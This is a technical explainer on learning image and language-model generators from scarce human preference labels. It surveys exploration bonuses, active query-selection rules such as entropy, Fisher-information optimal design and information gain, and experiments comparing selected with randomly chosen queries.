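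The researchers also tested HERO on images of hands, which Stable Diffusion often gets wrong. After 1,152 labels, 34.2% of the hands looked normal, up from 11.9%. D3PO, an earlier method that learned from human labels without a reward model, had reached 33.3% with 5,000 labels. The D3PO figure comes from its own paper, where different people judged the hands, so the claim that HERO is four times as efficient is approximate.

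Two evaluators trained the generator on the mountain prompt, one preferring green scenery and the other snow. When each then asked for a hiker looking at mountains, the images still reflected that evaluator's preference. This is only one case, but it is close to what the user in the running example wants.

### A bonus for unfamiliar images

Uehara and colleagues used a reward model to score images that nobody had labelled, as in the running example. Their method, SEIKO, follows the same cycle of scoring, refitting and updating. In each update, the program changes the generator's distribution p to maximise

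average of (r(x) + g(x)) − α × KL(p, original generator) − β × KL(p, previous generator)

The two KL terms are penalties for moving away from the original generator and from the previous round's version. They keep the new generator within the feasible space, since an image that the original could never produce still has zero probability. The term g(x) is an exploration bonus, which is larger for images whose reward is uncertain. With a linear head on frozen features, it is

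g(x) = C × min(1, √(φ(x)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x)))

where Σ adds up the products φφᵀ over all the images scored so far, I is the identity matrix, and C and λ are constants. Suppose there is a single feature, which equals 1 for images with fog and 0 for the rest, and λ is 1. The bonus for a foggy image is C if the user has scored no foggy images, C/2 after three, and C/10 after 99. The generator therefore makes more foggy images until the reward model has enough evidence about them. For neural networks, the researchers trained an ensemble on resampled data and used its highest prediction in place of r + g.

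They prove that the average shortfall from any competing generator is at most twice the average bonus. For a linear reward, this bound shrinks roughly as d/√K, where d is the number of features and K the number of labels. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 26 with 512 features and 400 labels, which is too large to be informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With eight features and the same number of labels, it is 0.4. This is another reason to reduce the number of features when labels are scarce.

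In the image experiment, the LAION Aesthetics Predictor took the place of the human. It gave 15,360 scores in four rounds that doubled in size from 1,024 to 8,192. A person who took five seconds per score would need about 21 hours. The average scores of the final images were:

| Method | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| SEIKO with the linear bonus | 8.17 |
| SEIKO with an ensemble | 7.77 |
| All labels collected at the start | 7.22 |
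| Labels in rounds, without the bonus or the penalty for leaving the previous generator | 6.24 |
| Standard reinforcement learning on the scores, without a reward model | 6.13 |
| Guidance of a frozen generator | 5.78 |

Collecting labels in rounds did worse than collecting them all at the start, unless the method also had the bonus and the penalty. In the fish experiment, collecting labels in rounds helped even without the bonus or the penalty, perhaps because the generator stayed frozen and couldn't drift towards the reward model's mistakes. Uehara and colleagues removed the bonus and the penalty together, so their results don't show which of the two mattered more.

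The simulated judge made the problem easier than a person would have, because its underlying score for an image never changes and depends only on CLIP features. The researchers also used this judge to evaluate the final images, so the score of 8.17 shows that SEIKO can raise the judge's score with limited queries, but not that people would like the images more.

### Penalising uncertain samples

In *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design*, Gadot, Gal and colleagues (2025) treated uncertainty in the opposite way. They trained a language model to write workflows, which chain together several image models and editing steps. Running a complex workflow can take about a minute, so for training they fitted reward models that predict the quality score from the text of the prompt and workflow, without producing an image.

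The policy may find workflows that one reward model happens to overrate, so Gadot and colleagues trained an ensemble on different splits of the data. They set the reward to the average prediction, or to zero if the standard deviation of the predictions exceeded a threshold. HPS v2, an existing model that predicts human preferences, rated the full system above a version without this cutoff in 55% of comparisons, with a standard error of about 2 points, which is a real but modest gain. The training scores also came from existing preference predictors, and people judged images only in a final user study.

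Uehara and colleagues reward uncertainty because the next round's labels for the unfamiliar images can correct the reward model. Gadot and colleagues collected no new labels during policy training, so a mistake would have stayed in the reward model while the policy exploited it. A user with 400 scores could reasonably give a bonus for uncertainty while scores remain and a penalty once they run out. But a reward of zero is only a penalty if ordinary rewards are positive. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so it would need a different cutoff value.

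### Searching a few directions of noise

*Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) introduces O³, a method that looks for one excellent image without changing the generator. It searches among mixtures of the starting noise from a few example images. Three examples give a space with only two dimensions, and 90 examples give 89. A standard optimiser then fits a simple model of how the score varies across this space and uses it to choose the next point to try.

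The mixtures need scaling because high-dimensional random noise nearly always has about the same length, and the generator works badly with noise of any other length. A plain average of two noise samples is about 71% as long as it should be. O³ chooses mixing weights whose squares add up to 1, which preserves the length. For two equal parts, each weight is 0.71 instead of 0.5.

Willis and colleagues tested the search by giving the generator the prompt "A vehicle" and using PickScore to rate each image against a more specific hidden description. With 100 evaluations in 2 or 8 dimensions and 1,000 in 89 dimensions, O³ found clearly better images than the best of the same number of random samples. In two dimensions, random search within the space did nearly as well as the optimiser, so the choice of space mattered more there than the search method.

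A budget of 100 evaluations would suit a human judge, but the image scores in these experiments came from PickScore and a similar model, ImageReward. The researchers list human judges as future work. PickScore's scores are repeatable, whereas a person's would be noisier and would probably require more evaluations.

### Reward models for generators with few steps

Many newer generators produce an image in about four denoising steps instead of 50 or more. Methods that tune ordinary diffusion models on scores tend to make these faster generators' images blurry. Following the reward's gradient works better, but many useful scores, such as a count of objects or a person's like or dislike, have no gradient. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) solve this in *TDM-R1* by training a reward model online to imitate the scores and using its gradient to update the generator.

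For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images and the scorer rates them. The program splits the group into images that score above and below the average. It then trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss to give the better set a higher total, with more weight on images whose scores are far from the average. The generator adds no randomness after the initial noise, so each half-finished image leads to exactly one finished image and can take its score. A single score therefore provides a training example at every generation step.

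On GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the right objects, numbers and colours, the four-step generator improved from 61% to 92%. The slower model it was derived from, which runs its network 80 times per image, scored 63%. Luo and colleagues mention human likes and dislikes as a type of reward the method could use, but the GenEval scores come from object detectors. The reward model is a full diffusion model rather than a small head, and its purpose is to supply a gradient. The scorer still has to rate every image the generator makes during training, so a budget of 400 human scores would run out very quickly.

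## Rules for choosing which samples to show

A user who can give 400 scores can judge only a small part of the generator's images, so the choice of images to show matters. Most selection rules approximate the same ideal.

### The ideal question

The best question is the one whose answer would improve the policy most. Let V(y) be the expected quality of the policy that training would produce after answer y, and V₀ the expected quality without asking. Adding over the possible answers,

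value of a question = sum of P(y) × V(y) − V₀

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly defines the value of an assistant's clarifying question as the expected reward of acting after the user answers. This works if the assistant can quickly determine what it would do after each possible answer.

A program training an image generator can't choose questions by testing every possible answer. With 1,000 candidate images and ten possible scores for each, it would have to refit the reward model and retrain the generator 10,000 times to choose one question. It would also have to judge the resulting generators by the user's true taste, which it doesn't know. The best set of 20 questions isn't always the 20 that look best separately, so the program would have to compare whole sets. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 images from 1,000.

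Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the policy in the calculation but simplify the rest:

1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the labels so far, and train a policy for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that is expected to reduce that uncertainty most.

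Their example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods, and either of two routes might be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn. A rule that tries to learn every reward equally well would need four.

The method still requires several policies. Lindner and colleagues save time by updating them only at intervals and starting from the previous versions, but an image generator would need several extra training runs even so.

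Sometimes the best policy depends on a single number. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical case in which clinicians compare treatment outcomes. The right decision for a type of patient depends only on the proportion of those patients for whom treatment gives the preferred outcome, so the program chooses the question whose answer reveals the most about that proportion.

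Most other rules ignore the policy and choose the samples from which the reward model would learn most. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this may waste questions on situations that the policy already avoids.

### Entropy and disagreement

The simplest rule for comparisons is to ask about the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first image, the entropy of the answer is

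H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first sample in a pair. The entropy of the person's answer is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. The program computes p for every candidate pair and shows the pairs with p closest to 0.5. This requires only one reward model.

However, a prediction of 0.5 can mean two different things. The user may really be indifferent, or the reward model may not know which image the user would like. More labels help only in the second case. An ensemble can often tell the two apart, as in this example with three reward models:

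| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the three models | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.06 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.19 bits |

The two pairs have the same entropy, but ensemble disagreement, the variance in the fourth row, is higher for pair B. Suppose that each of the three models starts with a credibility of one third and the user picks the first image. For pair B, the credibilities become 13%, 33% and 53%. For pair A, they don't change, because all three models gave that answer the same probability.

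The last row is a more exact version of the same idea. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, define it as

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Information gain is the total uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the correct model were known. Information gain and variance usually rank pairs similarly, but they differ when predictions are close to 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21, but the second set has about three times the information gain, because a surprising answer would almost rule out the model that predicted 0.01.

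Both measures need several reward models, and a variance computed from three predictions is a rough estimate. Zhou and Biyik avoid training an ensemble by restricting the network's weights to a small number of directions and keeping a probability distribution over positions along them. They update this distribution after every answer with an extended Kalman filter (a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings). The program can then draw any number of reward models from it. In simulated control tasks, the method learned from labels at least as efficiently as the alternatives they tested, including ensembles, and ran much faster.

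### Fisher information and optimal design

Long before neural networks, statisticians worked on the similar problem of choosing experiments to estimate unknown quantities as precisely as possible. They used Fisher information, which measures how much information the data provide about those quantities.

Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a linear head on CLIP embeddings. For a pair of images, let z be the difference between their feature vectors. The Fisher information matrix for a set of comparisons is

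F = sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ

The inverse of F approximates the uncertainty about the learned weights. For a given z, each comparison adds to F in proportion to p(1 − p), the variance of the user's answer. This variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so it takes almost three comparisons at p = 0.9 to provide as much information as one at p = 0.5. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

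The entropy rule would rank two nearly identical images near the top because their p is almost exactly 0.5, but their z is close to zero, so the answer would provide almost no information. Choosing images that differ more makes z larger but usually moves p away from 0.5. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the information z²p(1 − p) is 0.20 for a reward gap of 1, reaches a maximum of 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, where the user would choose the better image 92% of the time, and falls to 0.17 for a gap of 5.

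When there are many features, F is a matrix, and the program needs a way to turn it into one number. Two criteria are common:

- **D-optimal design** chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of F as large as possible. This minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie.
- **G-optimal design** chooses the comparisons that minimise the largest value of zᵀF⁻¹z over all candidate pairs. This quantity is the variance of a predicted reward gap, so the criterion improves the least certain prediction.

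When choosing one pair at a time, the D-optimal choice is the pair with the largest p(1 − p) zᵀF⁻¹z. A common shortcut for G-optimal design is to pick the pair with the largest zᵀF⁻¹z. Uehara and colleagues gave their generator an exploration bonus with nearly the same form.

For example, suppose the user's earlier answers have given F a value of 10 for colour and 1 for composition, with zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 10. An even comparison between two images that differ by 1 in colour would raise the determinant to 10.25, whereas one between images that differ by 1 in composition would raise it to 12.5. The program should therefore ask about composition.

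All of this depends on p, which comes from a reward model that may be badly wrong. If training for too long has inflated the model's reward gaps, a rule based on p(1 − p) will skip many useful questions, so it makes sense to check the predicted probabilities against some held-out answers first.

### Active Reward Modeling

Fisher information is harder to use with a neural network because the network's output isn't a weighted sum of fixed features. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) avoids this problem by applying Fisher information only to the network's last layer.

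The reward model's last layer is usually a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Each round, the program treats those outputs as fixed features, uses D-optimal design to choose a batch of comparisons, and collects the labels. It then retrains the whole network, which changes the features for the next round.

D-optimal design balances coverage against difficulty. The zzᵀ part favours pairs that differ in ways the labels haven't yet covered, and the p(1 − p) part favours pairs with moderate reward differences over pairs where the better option is obvious. Shen and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional points. The entropy rule chose points with similar predicted rewards, and a rule that maximised the predicted difference kept comparing extreme points with many others. D-optimal design spread its choices out and often compared several points with a shared anchor point.

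The main experiments compared eight rules on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using labels from gold reward models. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the most accurate rankings of test answers and varied least between runs. One of these versions also counted the information from earlier labels. Both did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Every rule became more efficient when it could compare answers to different prompts, and the entropy rule gained the most.

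Those results may not carry over to a budget of 400 labels, because even the smallest batch had 125 comparisons, nearly a third of that budget. The method also depends on informative features, and after 20 labels the last layer of a new network reflects little of the user's taste. Computing F from frozen CLIP embeddings is probably safer, at least in the early rounds.

### Uncertainty relative to the reward gap

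Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* that D- and G-optimal design optimize for the wrong goal. Both aim for precise estimates, but predicting which answer a person prefers only requires determining whether the reward gap is above or below zero.

They illustrate this with four pairs, each with a confidence interval for its reward gap. Pairs 1 and 4 have the widest intervals, so G-optimal design would select them first. But the whole interval for pair 1 lies above zero, which means the winner is already clear. The interval for pair 2 is narrower but includes zero, so asking about pair 2 is more useful.

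Their first algorithm divides the uncertainty by the gap. It chooses how often to ask about each pair so as to minimise the largest value of

√(zᵀF⁻¹z) / |reward gap|

Nobody knows the true gaps in advance, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. It starts with a warm-up phase based on G-optimal design. After each later round, it drops the pairs whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold, and concentrates on the pairs that remain. Once it has settled every pair, it repeats all the questions from these rounds, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers.

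Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the final reward model predicts the right winner for every pair. Easier sets of pairs need fewer labels, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that no pair is exactly tied. The engineer must also know a lower limit for p(1 − p). Even with eight features, the warm-up formula requires hundreds of thousands of labels. Zhao and Jun tested a simplified version of the algorithm with five warm-up labels per feature.

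Their second algorithm is much more practical. It subtracts the gap instead of dividing by it, and always asks about the pair with the largest

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward gap|

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a half-width of 2 scores −1, so the program doesn't ask about it. A pair with a gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.6 scores 0.4, so it is worth asking about even though its interval is much narrower.

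To show how many labels this can save, Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d pairs that each depend on a different feature. All the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that chooses pairs only by interval width needs about d/ε² labels, because it keeps selecting every pair until it has settled the hardest one. The subtraction rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the width rule needs 2,000 labels and the subtraction rule needs 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

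Zhao and Jun tested the subtraction rule on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, using a linear head on frozen text embeddings and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with the rule predicted test pairs more accurately than those trained with five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal design did well early but then levelled off, while choosing pairs with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers. Their rule again did best, but its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some confidence intervals for the improvements included zero.

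Getting every pair right is a questionable goal when labels are scarce. If two images differ in reward by 0.1, the user prefers the better one only 52.5% of the time. It would take roughly 1,500 answers about that pair to be reasonably sure which is better, and choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. The subtraction rule can therefore waste labels on near-ties, especially late in the budget, when the easier pairs are settled. A simple remedy is to stop asking about a pair once its whole interval lies within, say, 0.5 of zero. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

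### Choosing images to score

When the user gives scores instead of comparisons, the factor p(1 − p) disappears. If the scores are equally noisy for all images, a linear head's uncertainty about the reward of image x is

variance = σ² φ(x)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x)

Here σ² is the noise variance of a score, and Σ and λ have the same meaning as in SEIKO's exploration bonus. The scores don't appear in the formula, so if the generator never changed, the program could choose all 400 images before the user gave the first score.

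With an ensemble of neural networks, the variance of their predicted scores serves the same purpose. For example, the variance is 0 if three networks predict 7, 7 and 7, and 6 if they predict 4, 7 and 10.

High variance alone is a poor reason to show an image, because the generator may never make anything like it again. The three images below would each come first under a different rule:

| Image | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Average + 2 standard deviations |
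|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse in fog | 8 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Lighthouse in neon colours | 6 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Abstract collage | 2 | 3 | 8.0 |

The foggy lighthouse has the highest predicted score. The collage is the most uncertain, but the user would probably dislike it, and training will steer the generator away from such images anyway. The neon lighthouse is the best choice according to the last column, and it might be better than anything the user has seen so far.

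Some of the budget should go to images that the reward model scores highly, because the policy moves towards them and overrated images do the most damage. But if the user sees only these images, the reward model gets few examples of what the user dislikes. A mixture seems best, with most of the feedback going to images whose predicted scores are high but uncertain.

The method that Lindner and colleagues propose handles this trade-off more directly. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an exact variance for each prediction, the program can calculate in advance how much a score would reduce the uncertainty about the difference between two policies. Suppose one candidate generator makes stormy seas and another makes calm ones, but both put a boat in every picture. The program would then request scores to learn about the weather rather than the boats, no matter how uncertain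 its predictions about the boats were.

### Filling a batch without near-duplicates

In the running example, the program chooses 20 images at once. If it takes the 20 with the highest variance, they may all be versions of the same strange picture, because whatever raises the variance of one raises the variance of the others. The user would then answer nearly the same question 20 times.

The determinant used in D-optimal design accounts for this overlap. Suppose Σ + λI starts as the 2×2 identity matrix, and the candidates are two identical images with features (2, 0) and a third with features (0, 1.5). If each image is scored separately, the identical images rank highest, because φᵀφ is 4 for each of them and 2.25 for the third. But choosing both identical images raises the determinant from 1 to 9, whereas choosing one of them and the third image raises it to 16.25.

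To fill a batch, the program can pick the best image, add its features to Σ as though the user had already scored it, recalculate the variances, and pick the next. Twenty passes over 1,000 candidates take only 20,000 quick calculations. The same works for comparisons, using the predicted p in place of the unknown answer.

Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They start with the determinant for the whole pool, calculate how sensitive it is to each pair, and take the pairs with the greatest effect. This needs only one pass, but identical pairs get the same score, so the program may choose both. Removing near-duplicates from the pool first would prevent that. They also tested BatchBALD, which estimates the joint information gain of a batch, but it was less accurate than D-optimal design.

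Clustering can also keep a batch varied. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) teach simulated robots to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Their program groups similar situations into clusters and selects at least one situation from each to ask about. It assigns more of the remaining questions to clusters where previous answers differed most from its predictions. For example, a cluster weighted 50% would get 10 of 20 questions.

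For images, the program could cluster CLIP embeddings in the same way. Clustering doesn't need a reliable reward model, so it is useful in the first round, when the model's uncertainty estimates are mostly uninformative.

### Synthesised queries

All these rules choose from existing samples. If none of the samples is informative, the program can make new ones designed to be informative.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, did this for a simulated agent that collects apples without falling off a cliff. People first explored the environment, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. The researchers could then create video clips of dangerous behaviour without the agent doing anything dangerous. For each clip, a contractor drew a reward sketch, a curve showing how good or bad each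 moment was.

They collected the sketches in two stages. The first 500 covered clips of random actions, and they trained a reward model on them. For each of the next 200 clips, the program used gradients to adjust a sequence of actions, maximizing the predicted reward for half of the clips and minimizing it for the other half. The first stage took 8 hours of a contractor's time and the second took 2.

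Random clips rarely show the events that matter. Only about 10 of the 500 showed the agent eating an apple. Clips with extreme predicted rewards also reveal the reward model's mistakes. If the model gives a high reward to useless behaviour, the program will find clips of it and show them to a person before the policy can exploit the mistake.

The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. Its performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. The researchers varied the number of sketches by taking fractions of the combined set, so the result doesn't show how much the synthesised clips contributed.

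More informative questions can improve the learned reward far more than they improve the policy. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes CRED, a system that generates pairs of routes for a person to compare. With ten simulated users, CRED cut the error in the learned reward by 84% in a grid world and 97% on real street maps, compared with the best alternative. Policy accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points in the grid world and 1 point on the maps, where it started at about 90%. This fits what Lindner and colleagues argue, that much of what a reward model learns doesn't affect which policy is best. It is also one reason to test whether a selection rule beats random choice in a full training loop.

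An image generator could use guidance to synthesise queries, steering a few images towards very high or very low predicted scores. The low-scoring images would probably be less useful, because the generator is moving away from them anyway. The high-scoring ones would show the user what the reward model currently rates most highly. But if the steering is too strong, the images may no longer look like anything the generator would normally make, and the user's scores for them would be wasted.

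## When selected samples beat random ones

A selection rule is only worth using if it does better than random choice with the same number of labels. Random choice is hard to beat because it takes no extra computation and doesn't rely on a reward model that may be wrong. Researchers have compared the two since 2017, and their results conflict.

### The 2017 test of disagreement

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed. A simulated judge labeled 700 pairs of clips for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The normal system sampled ten times as many pairs as the judge would see and kept those on which its three reward models disagreed most. Another version chose the pairs at random, with everything else unchanged.

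On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement made the policy worse than choosing them at random. The results are learning curves averaged over three or five runs, so small differences could be luck. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation. Each pair's variance is estimated from only three predictions, so the top tenth will include many pairs whose variance was overestimated.

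### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

Later researchers also found that elaborate selection rules often did little better than random choice. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggested a reason in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied PEBBLE, which stores past behaviour and keeps training the policy on it. The clips people are asked to compare can therefore come from much older versions of the policy. Such a comparison may reveal a lot about the reward function as a whole but concern situations the current policy never encounters. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

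The demonstration used a point that moves across a square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), by at most one unit in each direction per step. The true reward is the negative distance to the goal. The budget was eight comparisons between clips of five steps each. After a random first comparison, one version kept choosing at random from the stored clips, another chose the pair with the most disagreement, and a third chose only clips of recent behaviour. The first two often chose clips from places that the policy no longer visited. The third learned clearly better.

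Hu and colleagues also give a simple bound to explain why this helps:

error in the policy's estimated value ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error on what the current policy does, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and α is the error from estimating long-run rewards. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can increase the value error by as much as 1. The reward model's errors on other behavior don't appear in the formula. But the bound covers only the current policy, and the next update may lead to behavior that the reward model gets wrong.

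The remedy was to pick pairs at random from the last 10 runs of the policy (30 or 60 for the robot-arm tasks), whereas PEBBLE's settings allowed the last 100. The table compares the full method with PEBBLE and SURF, which both choose pairs by disagreement. The figures are average scores over five runs, except for the door task, where they are success rates.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Recent behaviour | Training on the true reward |
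|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

These figures overstate the effect of the choice of questions, because the full method made two other changes. Half of the experience used to train the policy came from recent runs, and the program made 20 cropped copies of every labelled pair. In a separate test on three tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only how PEBBLE chose clips, and its performance improved considerably. The new method also did better than PEBBLE in a small test on the running cheetah, with 100 labels from two people.

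The policy learned less from the same number of labels when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole store of past behaviour. But the program drew those older clips at random, so the result doesn't rule out that better-chosen ones would help. The pool can also be too recent, since clips from very few runs tend to look alike and comparing them reveals little.

Hu and colleagues point out that query-policy misalignment doesn't arise in methods that train only on fresh behaviour. The 2017 system was one of these, so misalignment can't explain much of its trouble with selecting queries by disagreement. The image generator in the running example also makes new images every round, so the problem shouldn't arise there either. Because the new method chose at random within its recent pool, the main comparison supports drawing queries from recent behaviour but doesn't show whether selection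 within that pool would help.

### Why fresh samples become more informative

Theory also suggests that random choice from the current policy should work well. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They measure how well the policy's samples cover what matters for the best policy. The coverage number C is the smallest number for which, in every direction of the feature space,

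variance under the best policy ≤ C × variance under the current policy

Suppose the user's ideal generator varies the amount of fog a lot, but the current generator hardly varies it. If the variances differ by a factor of 50, C is at least 50, and random samples reveal little about the user's taste in fog. As the generator improves, C falls, so the next batch of random samples is more informative.

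Let R limit how far the best policy can be from the starting one, and let ε be the error that remains. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the number of labels needed is:

- **Labels only from the starting policy:** C/ε²
- **Labels from the current policy in each round:** the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900. No selection rule is involved. The theorem assumes known features and requires a batch size of at least about C in each round, so it gives no guarantee for a user who provides 20 labels per round, unless the generator's coverage is good from the start.

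Kim and colleagues trained a language model for five rounds to summarise posts, with new summaries each round. This worked much better than five passes over the first round's summaries, where performance levelled off and then fell. The version with new summaries also received five times as many labels, though, so the experiment shows that fresh labels are useful, but not how many labels they save.

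Kim and colleagues also propose taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from a G-optimal design computed before training. They prove that two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on C. The design deliberately covers every direction in the feature space. Hu and colleagues got worse results when half of the questions concerned older clips, but those clips were whatever the policy had happened to do. The design still needs roughly dR²/ε² labels, or 20,000 for eight features with the same R and ε.

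### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari and colleagues tested selection among fresh samples directly. They trained Gemma, an open language model from Google with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts. They compared four procedures:

1. **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the answers. The program collects the labels, fits the reward model, and then trains the policy.
2. **Periodic:** the program repeats this process every 400 batches, with answers from the latest policy.
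3. **Online:** the program adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels.
4. **Information-directed exploration:** the program works as in the online procedure, but uses uncertainty to choose which answers to compare.

The last two procedures both generate sixteen answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The online procedure gets feedback on a random pair, while the exploration procedure gets feedback on the pair whose predicted outcome probability varies most across a 100-member ensemble. Both train their policies in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of selection fairly well.

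The 100 members of the ensemble share one large network and differ only in the small networks on top, because 100 full language models would take far too much computation. Together, the small networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each member sums the outputs of a trained network and a random network that never changes. The random networks make the members' predictions differ at first, and training brings them together where there are labels.

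One prompt asked whether a remark about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The most disputed pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral." The least disputed pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would reveal at most a preference about wording. Random selection uses part of the budget on pairs like that.

The tenfold reduction described earlier, from 200,000 labels to fewer than 20,000, compares the exploration procedure with the offline one, so it combines the effects of online updating and selection. The online procedure, which doesn't select samples, also did much better than the offline one, but Asghari and colleagues show its results only as a curve and don't say how many fewer labels it needed. The periodic procedure doesn't help separate the two effects, because at 20,000 labels it is still in its first 400 batches (25,600 labels), when all answers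 come from the starting policy.

The online procedure also differs from the offline one in more than its timing. One addition is the affirmative nudge, a small positive constant added to the policy's training signal. For an answer Y compared with Y′, the signal is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + nudge

If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, the signals without a nudge are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change them to +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but also limited the improvement. Asghari and colleagues don't explain this in detail. Equal and opposite signals may let training make both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further, and the nudge may counteract this. Both the online and the exploration procedures use the nudge,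 so it can't explain the difference between them.

All of these labels came from a reward model rather than from people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. Its scores were turned into random choices with the Bradley–Terry model, on which the smaller reward models were also based. The same Gemini-based reward model then measured how often the trained policy beat the starting one. Real people change their minds and get tired, and they may find disputed pairs especially hard to judge.

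The paper also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the exploration and offline results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. If both curves continue, a million labels with exploration would match a billion offline. The offline runs stopped at about 200,000, so that curve has to hold over a range 5,000 times longer than the one tested. The paper also leaves out details that other researchers would need to reproduce it.

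### Random Is Hard to Beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite result in four small language models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. The three sets of prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the judges ranged from DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, to GPT-5. In every case the program picked pairs of fresh answers either at random or by a two-step selection rule.

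The table shows how often the trained policy beat its starting version according to the judge that had labelled its training data. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Prompts | Policy | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 61% | 62% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 55% | 76% |
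| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 93% | 72% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 55% | 49% |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, policy and judge, and selection in the other 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so selection gives no consistent gain. Selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of questions and updates instead of 9. The extra time matters when an automatic judge answers immediately, but three more minutes of computing may be worthwhile if selection saves a person's time.

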